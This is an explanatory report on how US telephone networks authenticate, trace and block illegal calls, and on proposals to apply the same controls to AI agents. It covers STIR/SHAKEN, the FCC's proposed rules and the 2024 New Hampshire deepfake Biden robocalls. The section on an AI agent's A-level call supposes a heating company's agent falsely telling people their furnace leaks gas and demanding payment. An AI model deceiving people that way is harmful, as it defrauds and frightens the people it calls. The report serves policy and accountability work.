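# Caller authentication, traceback and blocking as controls on AI agents

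## How telephone networks deal with bad callers, and why the method is proposed for AI agents

Telephone companies and regulators, especially in the United States, use three measures against illegal calls. Caller authentication attaches a signed statement about the caller to each call. Traceback follows a bad call from company to company until it reaches the one that put it on the network. Blocking stops the call, or shuts out the company that carries it. The measures were developed largely in response to robocalls, which are calls that use an automatic dialler or a recorded or artificial voice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), people in the US received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, including lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders. Some engineers and researchers now propose similar measures for AI agents, which are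 programs that use an AI model to take actions, such as calling, messaging or browsing, without a person approving each step.

Suppose such an agent keeps placing harmful calls. The person who answers can hang up, report the call and block the number, but the next call may show a different number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under US law, so calls that use them generally need the recipient's consent. But penalties are hard to collect. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC referred nine cases to the Department of Justice between January 2018 and November 2023, and that the department actively pursued payment in two. The company that supplies the AI model could cut the agent off if it learned of the calls and the agent ran on its servers. Otherwise,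 it is up to the telephone companies, which can refuse calls and close accounts. They act on numbers, accounts and other companies, and the routing data they check does not show whether an AI will be speaking.

### The path of a call

Most calls between customers of different telephone companies pass along a chain of providers. The originating provider puts its customer's call on the network. If it has no direct connection to the terminating provider, which serves the dialled number, it sends the call through one or more intermediate providers. Calls from abroad enter through a gateway provider, a US-based intermediate provider that takes calls directly from foreign ones. An FCC order calls gateway providers' networks the key entry point for foreign robocalls (Federal Register, 2022). Some callers buy service from a reseller that uses another company's network, so the originating provider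 may never have dealt with the person who made the call.

*Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) describes the older telephone network as a small group of carriers that trusted one another to pass on the caller's number accurately, with no technical check. This worked while the carriers were few, easy to identify and within reach of the law. Voice over IP (VoIP), which carries calls as internet data, removed all three conditions. A company could now offer telephone service from outside the country whose numbers it used. *Secure Telephone Identity Revisited BoF Results in Motivated Working Group* (Johnston, 2013) reports that the number of carriers grew from "dozens to tens of thousands". Calls had typically crossed two local carriers and one long-distance carrier, but could now cross several levels of wholesalers and resellers.

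The calling side fills in the caller ID. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither the signalling system of the older network nor the protocol that sets up VoIP calls has a built-in check of the calling number. This allowed spoofing, which means showing a number or name that the caller has no right to use. Engineers could not prevent it by making every call show the number of its own line, because some callers have good reason to show a different one. A doctor who rings a patient from a personal mobile wants the surgery's number to appear, and a call centre shows the number of the company it works for.

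Peterson and colleagues distinguish callers who spoof a number to impersonate a particular person or bank from callers who only want to be hard to find. The second group can use any number, including one that nobody uses. Random numbers slowed tracing because investigators had to search each carrier's records for each call using the dialled number and the time.

### Signatures and certificates

The remedy that the industry adopted is to have a telephone company sign the caller ID. A digital signature depends on a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a short string, the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that string against the message. If someone changes one digit of the message, or signs with a different key, the check fails. The message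 itself stays readable. (The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, speaks of "encrypting" call information, but the operation is signing.)

A public key alone does not show whose it is, and a fraudster can generate a pair of keys in a moment. A certification authority therefore issues a certificate, a file it signs to confirm that a given public key belongs to a given company. Whoever receives a signed call then needs to trust only the authorities, of which the US telephone system has 11. A governance body sets the conditions under which a telephone company can obtain a certificate and those under which it loses one. Certificates also expire, so companies must keep showing that they are entitled to them.

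These checks identify the telephone company, but not the caller. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), a research paper on caller ID, says that the US system authenticates the carrier but relies on the carrier's "word of mouth" for the number itself. A careless or dishonest company can therefore put a valid signature on a false claim about the number, and checking at the other end will not expose it.

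### Attestation, traceback and blocking

The signed statement is called an attestation, and North American telephone companies produce it using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The originating provider grades the call A-level if it vouches for both the customer and the customer's right to the number, B-level if it vouches only for the customer, and C-level if it vouches for neither. The attestation travels with the call as long as every link uses internet technology. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) notes that older links drop it.

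Traceback follows a call backward from the terminating provider toward the originating provider. When the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of telephone companies, identifies a suspicious calling campaign, it asks the terminating provider which company passed it the call. It then asks that company the same question, and continues up the chain until it finds the originating provider or can trace the call no further. FCC rules require companies to cooperate within 24 hours. The originating provider must then investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, by closing the account if necessary.

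Blocking means refusing to deliver a call, or refusing everything from one source. A terminating provider can drop a call because of a poor attestation and a suspicious calling pattern, and it must drop calls that show certain numbers that never place calls, such as a bank's incoming-only line. Providers must also refuse calls that come directly from a telephone company not listed in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC can also restrict the supply of numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that on 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

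Each measure depends on the other two. An attestation gives the terminating provider evidence for blocking a call, but doesn't stop the call by itself. It also helps investigators trace the call faster, because the signature identifies the company that signed. Traceback needs companies to keep records and answer investigators' questions, and a company that ignores the questions risks removal from the database, which is a form of blocking. Blocking needs good information about where calls come from. A spoofed number may belong to an uninvolved subscriber, so blocking the number alone can block that subscriber's calls while the bad caller switches to another number.

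The system also depends on the phone companies' diligence, and the FCC concedes that its measures are "only as effective as the voice service providers that implement them". Still, it works through providers because checking them is a far smaller job than checking callers. In April 2026 the database listed 10,872 providers, while the US had 471 million retail telephone connections in June 2024, the latest count.

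### The proposal to copy the model

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a case much like the one above. A user sets up an AI agent to run scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents, possibly on several companies' services, that call victims through a telephone service. In the paper's scheme, every sub-agent carries an identifier that names the company deploying it and links it to the parent agent. The telephone service stores the identifier with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take those records to the deploying companies, with a warrant if they need one, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

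This is traceback with extra steps before the originating provider. Without the identifiers, the police would mainly have to follow internet addresses, if the telephone service had recorded them. The weakness is that a scammer's sub-agents have no reason to present an identifier. The paper's possible answer is for the telephone service to refuse access to any agent without one, so the scheme also depends on blocking.

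Chris Wendt argued directly for the comparison in March 2026, at a Geneva workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The programme lists his talk in a session on trust and governance for AI agents (ITU, 2026). *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers* (Wendt, 2026) pairs lessons from the telephone network with their counterparts for agents. The basic lesson is that caller ID that wasn't tied to a verified caller led to widespread impersonation, and that agents without verified identities would repeat the problem at the scale of the internet.

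In telephony, holding a number does not by itself give a company the right to sign calls from it. Wendt wants the same distinction between identity and authorisation for agents. A hospital's scheduling agent might carry a valid credential that ties it to the hospital, but to ask a patient for a card number, Wendt would require it to have a separate, explicit permission that others can check.

Wendt puts most weight on accountability. The telephone chain runs from a policy body through a certification authority to a licensed telephone company and a registry of numbers, and a regulator can take away the company's right to operate. For an agent, the chain would have to end at an accountable person or corporation. A certificate, in Wendt's words, is "only as meaningful as the accountability of the entity holding it". As part of this argument, Wendt thinks an agent's identity should show whose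 law governs it, as the country code does for a telephone number. The telephone system's own cross-border arrangement covers only the United States and Canada.

A rule that agents need registered identities could bring business to Somos, where Wendt is a vice president. Somos administers the North American numbering plan and its toll-free numbers, and promotes its own "Trust Framework" that builds on STIR/SHAKEN. The company's biography page, *Chris Wendt*, lists Wendt as co-author of many of the STIR/SHAKEN specifications.

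That does not make the lessons wrong, and in several of them Wendt admits what the telephone industry failed to do in time. But Wendt gives no figures for the fraud that the telephone system has prevented, and others doubt that it has prevented much. Altwlkany and colleagues, who work for the communications company Infobip, write that the signing mechanisms "have, frankly, not been effective". Wendt concludes only that the model deserves serious consideration as a reference design, at least where agents use communications channels.

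A harder problem is that AI agents have no settled counterpart to the licensed company that stands between the regulator and the caller in telephony. That role might fall to the firm that supplies the model, the platform on which the agent runs, or the service through which it acts, and these may be three firms in three countries. International work on the question is at an early stage. In July 2026 the ITU (2026) announced a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, which planned to hold its first meeting in November and has common definitions among its first tasks.

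### Who runs the agent

An accountable person at the end of the chain is useful only if someone can find them and make them act. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and could stop it, and some operators are much easier to reach than others.

A pharmacy chain whose agent calls customers about prescriptions is an identified company. The public knows who it is, and a regulator can write to it, sue it or fine it without a traceback. The scammer in *IDs for AI Systems* is a platform customer, provided the sign-up details are genuine. The public does not know who is behind the calls, but the service the agent runs on has the scammer's name and account, and can close the account or hand over the records.

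A hidden operator makes sure those records lead nowhere, usually by registering under false details or using other people's connections. Peterson and colleagues anticipated such operators in 2014, before STIR/SHAKEN existed. If numbers are cheap and the organisations that issue them cannot or will not verify who is requesting them, robocallers can keep switching identities, however well each call is signed.

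The fourth kind of operator is distributed. For example, someone might publish an agent program that runs on a freely downloadable model, and a few thousand people might start copies on their own machines. An investigator may quickly find one of these people and persuade them to stop, but the other copies would keep running. Each case that follows tests a measure against all four kinds of operator, because a measure that works well on a pharmacy chain may do nothing about a program with thousands of owners.

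### Where an agent gets in

The channel an AI agent uses matters as much as who operates it. To call an ordinary US telephone number, an agent needs a telephone company to carry the call, and that company must appear in the FCC's database before other companies may accept its calls directly. In principle, someone can always find and question the first company that carried the call.

Telephone carriers also carry ordinary text messages, and they vet business senders before giving them access. However, the controls on texts are weaker than those on calls. According to the Congressional Research Service, the vetting is an industry practice that the FCC does not require, and texts have no equivalent of the Robocall Mitigation Database or STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's blocking rules for texts do not cover messages sent inside apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage.

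The web has no such point of entry. Anyone with an internet connection can send a request to a public website without a company vouching for them first. *Demystifying IP Registration*, a talk by El Cham (2026), describes the internet as a network of networks whose open standards let devices communicate across different technologies worldwide. Registries record which organisation holds each block of internet addresses, but an address does not identify the customer or program that sent a particular request. One individual's draft at the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, argues that protocols designed for human users provide no way to establish which agent took an action or whether it had permission. A website can refuse a request, but it usually has to decide without a signed statement of who sent it.

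## Signed caller ID in the United States

STIR/SHAKEN, the US system for signing caller ID, takes its name from two sets of specifications. The IETF wrote the underlying protocols, called STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited). Two industry bodies, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS) and the SIP Forum, then wrote SHAKEN, which specifies how carriers apply those protocols. Congress called for speedy implementation in a 2019 law, the TRACED Act. Providers have been deploying the system for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026).

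### What the provider signs

An internet-based call begins with an INVITE, a short request to open a call, in the format set by the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). Before the INVITE leaves, the originating provider's software writes and signs a small block of data called a PASSporT. The FCC lists its main contents as the signing company's name and digital signature, the caller's number and the attestation level. The technical standards add the number called, the time of signing and an origination identifier, a code the provider chooses to mark where on its network the call came from. The called number and the time make it hard to copy a valid PASSporT onto a different call.

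The provider places the PASSporT in the INVITE's Identity header, along with the web address of the certificate that holds the provider's public key. The header travels with the call through any intermediate providers. The terminating provider downloads the certificate, confirms that a recognised certification authority issued it, and checks the signature. It also compares the numbers in the PASSporT with those on the call to detect a caller ID that someone altered along the way.

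If everything matches, the terminating provider knows which company signed the call and which level that company chose. Its analytics software uses the level to help decide whether to block or label the call. According to the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2026), A-level calls are also eligible for branding shown to the recipient, such as a green tick.

A provider may give A-level only if it is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based network, has a direct, authenticated relationship with a customer it can identify, and has verified the link between that customer and the number on display. B-level requires the first two conditions but not the link to the number. C-level covers all other calls, including those where the signer has no relationship with the caller, such as a gateway provider passing on a foreign call. A B- or C-level call may well show its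 true number, but the signer doesn't know enough to rule out spoofing.

The condition about the number is the loosest, because the ATIS standard lets "service provider policy" determine what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. The standard adds only that a provider's reputation may depend on its rigor.

### Who may sign

In 2018, the telephone industry set up the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, under the auspices of ATIS, to govern the system. The Authority makes the rules and selects a Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv, to apply them. The Policy Administrator approves the certification authorities and gives each qualifying telephone company a Service Provider Code token. The company presents this token to a certification authority to get the certificate it needs to sign calls.

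To qualify, a company must have filed a current Form 499-A, the FCC's revenue form, and hold an Operating Company Number, an industry code for telephone companies. It must also be listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database and have certified there that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or follows the FCC's rules on robocall mitigation. The FCC complains that none of these requirements establishes whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

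Each company also signs an agreement to follow the standards, including those on attestation, and the Governance Authority can revoke its token for a breach. The authority told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked tokens only from companies that failed to pay fees or to supply the revenue data used to calculate them. It also revoked tokens after FCC enforcement actions. When it raised complaints about improper attestations with some providers, they either fixed the violations before losing their tokens or had their tokens revoked and later reinstated.

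STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) gives a more favourable account, citing the industry's ability to react quickly as one reason the system was left to it. In 2025 the authority removed and added many providers, but it did so in response to FCC enforcement and other orders, so the changes are weak evidence that the industry polices itself. The FCC suspects that the authority is too forgiving and relies on an overly formal complaints process, and has asked whether a lack of resources or fear of lawsuits holds it back.

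Certification authorities receive even less oversight. The Governance Authority has published no written policy for selecting them and, as far as the FCC knows, has never suspended or removed one. It also has no conflict-of-interest policy for a certification authority that shares an owner with a telephone company to which it issues certificates. FCC staff have heard that a few certification authorities issue a disproportionate number of the certificates used in improper attestations. The FCC calls these reports anecdotal and has asked for stronger evidence.

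Under a final rule that the FCC published in August 2025, a provider may hire another firm to do the technical work of signing calls, but the provider must decide the attestation level itself and use its own certificate. The signature therefore identifies the responsible company.

### An AI agent's A-level call

Suppose a heating company opens an account with a cloud calling platform, rents a telephone number from it and connects an AI agent that reminds customers about furnace inspections. The platform is a telephone company and puts the agent's calls on the network. It has the heating company's verified business details on file, and it assigned the company the number, which is the clearest way to establish a right to use it. All three conditions hold, so the platform signs the calls at A-level.

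If the agent starts falsely telling people that their furnace is leaking gas and that they must pay for a repair today, the A-level attestation is still correct, because the platform attested only to the customer and the number and was right about both. The basic PASSporT has no field for the purpose of the call, whether a machine is speaking or whether the recipient agreed to hear an artificial voice. An extension called Rich Call Data can add the purpose, but here the stated purpose would be furnace inspections. The platform also signs the call before anyone has spoken, so it cannot attest to what the agent says.

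The platform could not properly sign the calls at B-level to show its distrust, either. The FCC has proposed to prohibit providers from wilfully signing calls at a level lower or higher than the facts justify, and from basing levels on anything except the criteria. If the platform learns what the agent is doing, its remedy is to suspend the account.

The signature still helps an investigator because it identifies the platform, which knows the customer. How much this helps depends on the operator. The heating company is easy to find and has a business to lose. A hidden operator who registers with convincing false papers could get the same A-level attestation from an honest platform. The FCC's current rule requires originating providers to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, including knowing their customers, but it does not list specific checks. In April 2026 the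 FCC asked for comment on specific identification requirements. If the operators are distributed, each copy of the agent might call from its own properly rented number, and each signature would lead to only one of the people involved.

Small changes to the arrangement weaken the attestation. If the heating company rents its number from one telephone company and places calls through another, the second company cannot itself verify that the number belongs to the customer. It would normally give B-level attestation, even though the call is just as legitimate. If the heating company instead buys a ready-made agent from a start-up that resells the platform's calling service, the platform knows the start-up but may not know the heating company. With further layers of resale, several companies may stand between the platform and the person responsible. The FCC calls these two situations the "knowledge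 gap". The second seems likely to be common among AI agents, since many businesses will buy an agent as a finished service and never deal with a telephone company.

### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, publishes the most regular public figures. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports that 38.0% of calls were signed when they reached the terminating provider, the lowest share in 18 months. The share rose to 44.4% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and 54.8% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest the firm has recorded.

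The data come from hundreds of telephone companies that use the firm's products, and cover the calls they received from other companies. They are not a random sample of US calls, and the results depend on which companies are included. In its 2026 robocall report, TNS, which analyses call traffic for carriers, found a gap in signed traffic between the largest carriers and smaller ones, and warned that this was undermining progress against robocalls.

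TransNexus also reports how often calls at each level were robocalls. In the table, the last column multiplies the two before it.

| Level | Share of all arriving calls, August 2026 | Robocalls within that level | Robocalls per 1,000 arriving calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | about 5 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | about 2 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | about 6 |

(The three shares add up to 47.5%, not 54.8%. TransNexus does not explain the difference.)

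A C-level call was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call, but the level is too weak a signal to act on alone. A terminating provider that refused every C-level call would have stopped about six robocalls and 74 other calls per thousand arriving calls. A-level calls included nearly as many robocalls as C-level calls did, because A-level calls are much more common.

Companies that know their customers well can give more A-level attestations and probably attract fewer robocallers to begin with, so the lower robocall rate among A-level calls doesn't prove that attestation deters robocallers. Robocalls also include lawful messages, so these rates don't measure fraud.

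TransNexus separately tracks the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls. In August 2026 they gave A-level attestation to 71% of the calls they signed, down from 89.4% in September 2025 and 88.1% in December, and C-level to 27%. TransNexus calls these companies prolific, but because it ranks them by share, a company that signs few calls could make the list. The ten may also change from month to month, which makes the fall to 71% hard to interpret.

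### Signatures lost on older networks

The Identity header exists only in SIP. Many older networks use time-division multiplexing (TDM), which gives each call a fixed slot on a shared line, and they send the set-up information through a separate signalling system that has no place for the header. If a call crosses even one such network and then returns to an internet-based one, the next company has to write a new INVITE, which lacks the original PASSporT.

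This helps explain the gap TNS found. The largest carriers can pass signatures to one another over internet-based connections, while calls between smaller companies are more likely to cross an older, non-internet link. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises what 13 filers told the FCC when it reviewed the system for a report to Congress. Eight blamed non-internet links. Two trade associations, INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, complained that the gap distorts competition because smaller providers cannot give their customers the same protection as the largest carriers. Seth Walton of TNS attributed the gap partly to money, saying smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus".

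Old links can also help a company avoid being identified. TransNexus reported in its own filing that the share of calls arriving signed was falling while the number of companies authorised to sign was growing. It believed that more calls were travelling over non-internet links, and that some signers used these routes to "launder" their identity from their calls. A company using such a route can sign every call, as the rules require, without the signature reaching the terminating provider.

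The FCC also worries about deliberate routing, but the evidence is indirect because companies also choose routes by price, and a low-cost route may happen to include an old link. The trend has since reversed, with coverage rising by nearly 17 percentage points between September 2025 and August 2026. That could mean less laundering or just better connections.

Under current rules, the first intermediate provider to receive an unsigned call over SIP must sign it. This signature is a poor substitute for the original, because the provider normally has no relationship with the caller and can only give C-level attestation. If the new signature is then lost on another old link, later providers do not have to replace it.

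### A-levels without grounds

Better connections would not help with signatures that are false when the provider makes them. The clearest evidence of these is A-level signatures on calls from invalid numbers. No customer can have the right to use an invalid number, so these signatures are wrong whatever the provider believed. According to TNS data quoted by the FCC, certain top-tier carriers gave A-level signatures to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, while other carriers gave them to 57%.

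The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had A- or B-level attestations. A provider that signs a call at B-level doesn't claim that the caller has the right to use the number, so the combined figure doesn't show how many of the signatures were false.

Numeracle, a company that verifies business callers, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry A-levels, and took this as proof that trust in carriers' own attestations has failed. But some of those A-levels may be accurate. A fraudster who rents a number and calls from it makes an illegal call with a correct attestation, as the heating company's agent does. For the same reason, the 71% A-level share among TransNexus's ten signers does not measure false signing.

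Few in the industry deny that false A-level attestations are common, though. Five of the 13 filers raised the problem, including USTelecom, a broadband industry association, which said it was growing. T-Mobile reported seeing spoofed calls with A-level attestations. The FCC also acknowledged the problem in December 2025, in its second triennial report on the system's efficacy.

The FCC gives two different accounts of the cause in its May 2026 proposal. It first names a lack of specific rules on how to meet the criteria as the primary cause, but in the next paragraph it calls dishonest or negligent providers the "main driver". Clearer criteria will help a company that misunderstood the standard, but not one that profits from ignoring it. Numeracle argues that even ordinary companies have a conflict of interest, since they earn money from the volume of traffic they originate. Lingo Telecom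 gave A-level signatures to deepfake robocalls imitating President Biden, relying on its customer's general promise about the numbers it would use.

A signature with a false A-level still contains the name of the company that signed the call. ZipDX, a conferencing company active in robocall policy, and TransNexus both urge terminating providers to judge signers by their record. If most of a company's A-level calls have been unwanted, its next one deserves little trust. This is probably the best current use of the signature, since it doesn't depend on the signer's honesty. However, it works only if the signature reaches the terminating provider, and companies with bad records benefit most from routes that drop it.

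### The FCC's proposals

The FCC has proposed remedies for both failures, but none appears to have become a rule by early December 2026. In May 2026 the commissioners adopted proposed rules and invited comment on them, though the headline of TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* (2026) could suggest that the rules were final. In July the FCC (2026) still cited the May document as a notice of proposed rulemaking. In November it adopted rules on a different matter. They require VoIP providers to make national-security certifications before they get direct access to US numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

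The FCC (2025) proposed substitutes for the Identity header on older networks. PolicyRisk's *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks* reports that the FCC would accept certain ATIS frameworks as meeting the TRACED Act and asked for views on another. One method carries the authentication data inside the older signalling system. Another sends the PASSporT separately over the internet to a server, where the terminating provider collects it. Intermediate providers would have to pass this information on unaltered, except in cases of technical necessity or security threats.

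ATIS urged caution about turning its own specifications into law, telling the FCC that "[s]tandards are not a proxy for regulations" and that a mandate needs independent analysis of whether the method is viable. Several filers would rather replace the old networks. Numeracle accepts the separate internet route only as a stopgap until that happens. The Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet calling companies, wants all providers to convert by the end of 2028, or within two years of the rules taking effect if that is later. A substitute would close the gap sooner than replacing the networks would, but small carriers would have to buy equipment that they expect to retire.

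The FCC's call-branding proposal of October 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025), would require a terminating provider that shows an A-level mark on a customer's phone to show a verified caller name as well. A signature can show recipients that a number is genuine, but, as the FCC (2025) conceded, "it often does not let them know who is calling". Under the proposed rule, the heating company's name would appear on the screen when it called, which would make complaints easier. TNS objected that the FCC should first deal with unreliable A-levels. Otherwise, a displayed name could make a caller whom nobody had properly checked seem more credible.

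The May 2026 proposal would write the three attestation levels and their criteria into the FCC's own rules, so that the FCC could enforce them more easily. A provider could claim to know its customer only if it had carried out the FCC's customer checks, or the corresponding checks on a reseller. It would also need better evidence of the customer's link to the number. Having assigned the number itself would be enough, but a customer's general promise to use only legitimate numbers, like the one Lingo accepted, would no longer be sufficient.

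If another company assigned the number, the customer's own provider could present a delegate certificate, issued by that company to show that the holder may use the number. In 2024 the FCC declined to make originating providers accept these certificates, but it has now reopened the question. It also asks whether ordinary businesses should be able to use them. That would let the heating company place calls through a second provider and still earn A-level.

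TransNexus thinks the change for resellers may be the most consequential. The company that deals directly with the end user would have to decide the attestation level, even if it owns no network. The start-up that sells the heating company its agent might come under this rule if its service made it a voice provider. It could then have to obtain its own admission token, and calls would be signed with its certificate instead of the platform's. An investigator would start one step closer to the operator. The change would burden many small firms that have never had to deal with the signing system.

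The FCC would also ban providers from accepting unsigned SIP calls and from selling higher attestations. The Governance Authority would have to vet applicants more closely, collect evidence from the Industry Traceback Group and call-analytics companies, and report on its enforcement work every quarter. Because a bad provider can send many calls in a short time, the FCC asks whether ten business days is a reasonable limit for acting on evidence, and whether the worst cases warrant immediate suspension. Other parts of the proposal specify what telephone companies would have to learn about the companies that send them calls.

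Stricter criteria would make an A-level better evidence about the customer and the number, but it still would not be evidence about the conversation. The FCC asks whether, once A-levels are reliable, it should prohibit blocking or spam-labelling calls that carry them. Lawful callers would welcome that protection, but it would make this limit more serious because the heating company's agent would also qualify. Terminating providers would have to deliver the agent's false warnings, unlabelled, until the platform cut it off.

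## Tracing the New Hampshire deepfake calls of 2024

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI-generated imitation, or deepfake, of President Biden's voice. The call told Democrats to "save" their vote for November, although primary voters can also vote in the general election. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, within three weeks.

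### How Kramer set up the calls

The preparations took three days, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024). On Friday Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to send a robocall on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

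Kramer wanted a New Hampshire number on the caller ID because people are more likely to answer a local call. He used campaign-finance records to pick the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The recording also gave this number for opting out of further calls.

Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls in about an hour, using the equipment of a related company, Life Corp. Life handed the calls to originating providers, including Lingo Telecom. Lingo's records showed 3,978 of the calls, and Lingo had signed all of them at A-level. Its only basis for those signatures was a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had promised to verify numbers itself.

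The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) describes Lingo's conflicting explanations. Lingo first said that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls at A-level, and later that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. In May 2024 it disclosed that it had signed 13,235 calls from Life showing the former chair's number at A-level, more than Life said had been placed in total. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of its calculations. It concluded that the false A-level signatures had made other companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

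### From a complaint to a name

Traceback relies on telephone companies' records of who passed them each call, so it works even when the number on the screen is false. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because they were spoofed.

The number Kramer displayed also helped expose the calls. At 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the calls were scheduled to start, a man rang the former chair to return a call that the former chair had never made. Ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers had come in by about 8 p.m., and one of the callers described the message. If Kramer had displayed a number that nobody used, no one would have received these callbacks, although the press would probably still have picked up the story by Monday.

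| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 January | The former chair reports the calls to the New Hampshire attorney general's office. |
| 31 January | The Industry Traceback Group answers a subpoena. Its traceback shows Lingo as an originating provider and Life as Lingo's customer. |
| 6 February | The FCC demands that Lingo stop originating illegal robocalls, and tells other companies that they may block Lingo's traffic if it fails to act within 48 hours. State officials send similar demands to Life. |
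| 7 February | Life answers a subpoena and names Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. |
| 23 February | The magician publicly admits making the recording for Kramer. |
| 26 February | Kramer publicly accepts responsibility. |

Investigators therefore had Kramer's name 17 days after the calls and 16 days before the magician spoke publicly. The FCC does not say when each telephone company replied, so it is unclear how much of the time before 31 January the traceback took.

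The calls lasted about an hour, so even a much faster traceback would have come too late for the voters. The case was also fairly easy to trace, because the companies needed for the trace kept records and answered questions, and Kramer had ordered the calls from a commercial supplier that knew who he was. In this report's terms, he was a platform customer who believed that spoofing had made him a hidden operator.

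### How a traceback works

The TRACED Act provides for a single registered consortium to trace suspicious calls. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, has held that role since July 2020. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes the group's procedure.

Requests generally come from four kinds of source. Telephone companies on the group's steering committee can refer suspicious calls that their subscribers receive. Call-analytics firms can submit suspected fraud; YouMail, for example, passes on copies of voicemails that its users flag as robocalls. Law enforcement and regulators at any level of government can also make requests. So can organisations that scammers impersonate, such as banks and hospitals, though the group may charge them a fee. Complaints from individual recipients normally have to reach the group through one of these sources.

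The group opens a case only if the information comes from a credible and verifiable source, its staff consider the traffic fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case justifies the resources. Questions and answers then go through a secure online portal, where each company in turn names the company that passed it the call. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each company in the call's path. The 24-hour deadline for answers took effect on 8 January 2024, less than two weeks before the New Hampshire calls.

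A traceback that fails to reach the originating provider has hit what the FCC calls a dead end. The FCC does not define the term, but a traceback stops if a company refuses to answer or has no usable record of the call. Routing calls through foreign VoIP companies makes dead ends more likely, and the FCC says robocallers in both the US and other countries do it. When a traceback is complete, the group can refer the case to the FCC, the Justice Department or state attorneys general.

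### The yearly figures

The FCC publishes the group's results about a year late. In the table, the 2023 robocall figure is calculated from the change the FCC reports, and the share of live calls from the rows above it.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Live calls as a share of all tracebacks | 14% | 28% |
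| Completed tracebacks after which the originating provider warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |

In a live call, the caller talks to the recipient instead of playing a recording. The shares are correct only if the FCC counts live calls separately from robocalls. The FCC's wording is ambiguous, but it says that the total number of tracebacks rose, which would not be true if the robocall figures already included live calls.

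The FCC does not report how many tracebacks reached an originating provider, so there is no completion rate. The fall from 84% to 69% covers only completed tracebacks, and the FCC does not explain it. In nearly a third of the completed cases in 2024, the originating provider apparently neither warned nor cut off the caller. Of the 714 providers the group identified in its 2024 tracebacks, 275 had never appeared in one before.

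The 2025 figures do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) asked for the data by 1 May, and the agency did not release the previous year's report until 23 December.

### Fines, a settlement and an acquittal

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. Its staff had verified a sample of 3,000 spoofed calls. The commissioners charged $1,000 for each, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer had confirmed receiving notice of the proposed fine in May but never contested it. The final order gave him 30 days to pay.

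The FCC found him, but there is no sign that he has paid the fine. The agency referred it to the Justice Department on 3 December 2024, and its report to Congress records no money collected that year under the law he broke. The report does not cover later collections.

Lingo settled in August 2024 with the FCC, which had proposed a $2 million fine. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, check its customers more thoroughly and follow strict rules on signing calls. The FCC's published accounts do not confirm that Lingo paid, but it had a stronger reason to pay than Kramer did, because it needs the FCC's permission to operate as a telephone company.

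New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for impersonating a candidate and for voter suppression, a felony that carried three and a half to seven years in prison, according to Fortune (2024). Kramer denied suppressing turnout, noting that Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, and said he meant the calls as a warning about AI. He was acquitted of the voter suppression charges, as Swenson reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire brought a federal civil suit. Swenson also reports that Kramer faced civil damages under federal law, but mentions no payment.

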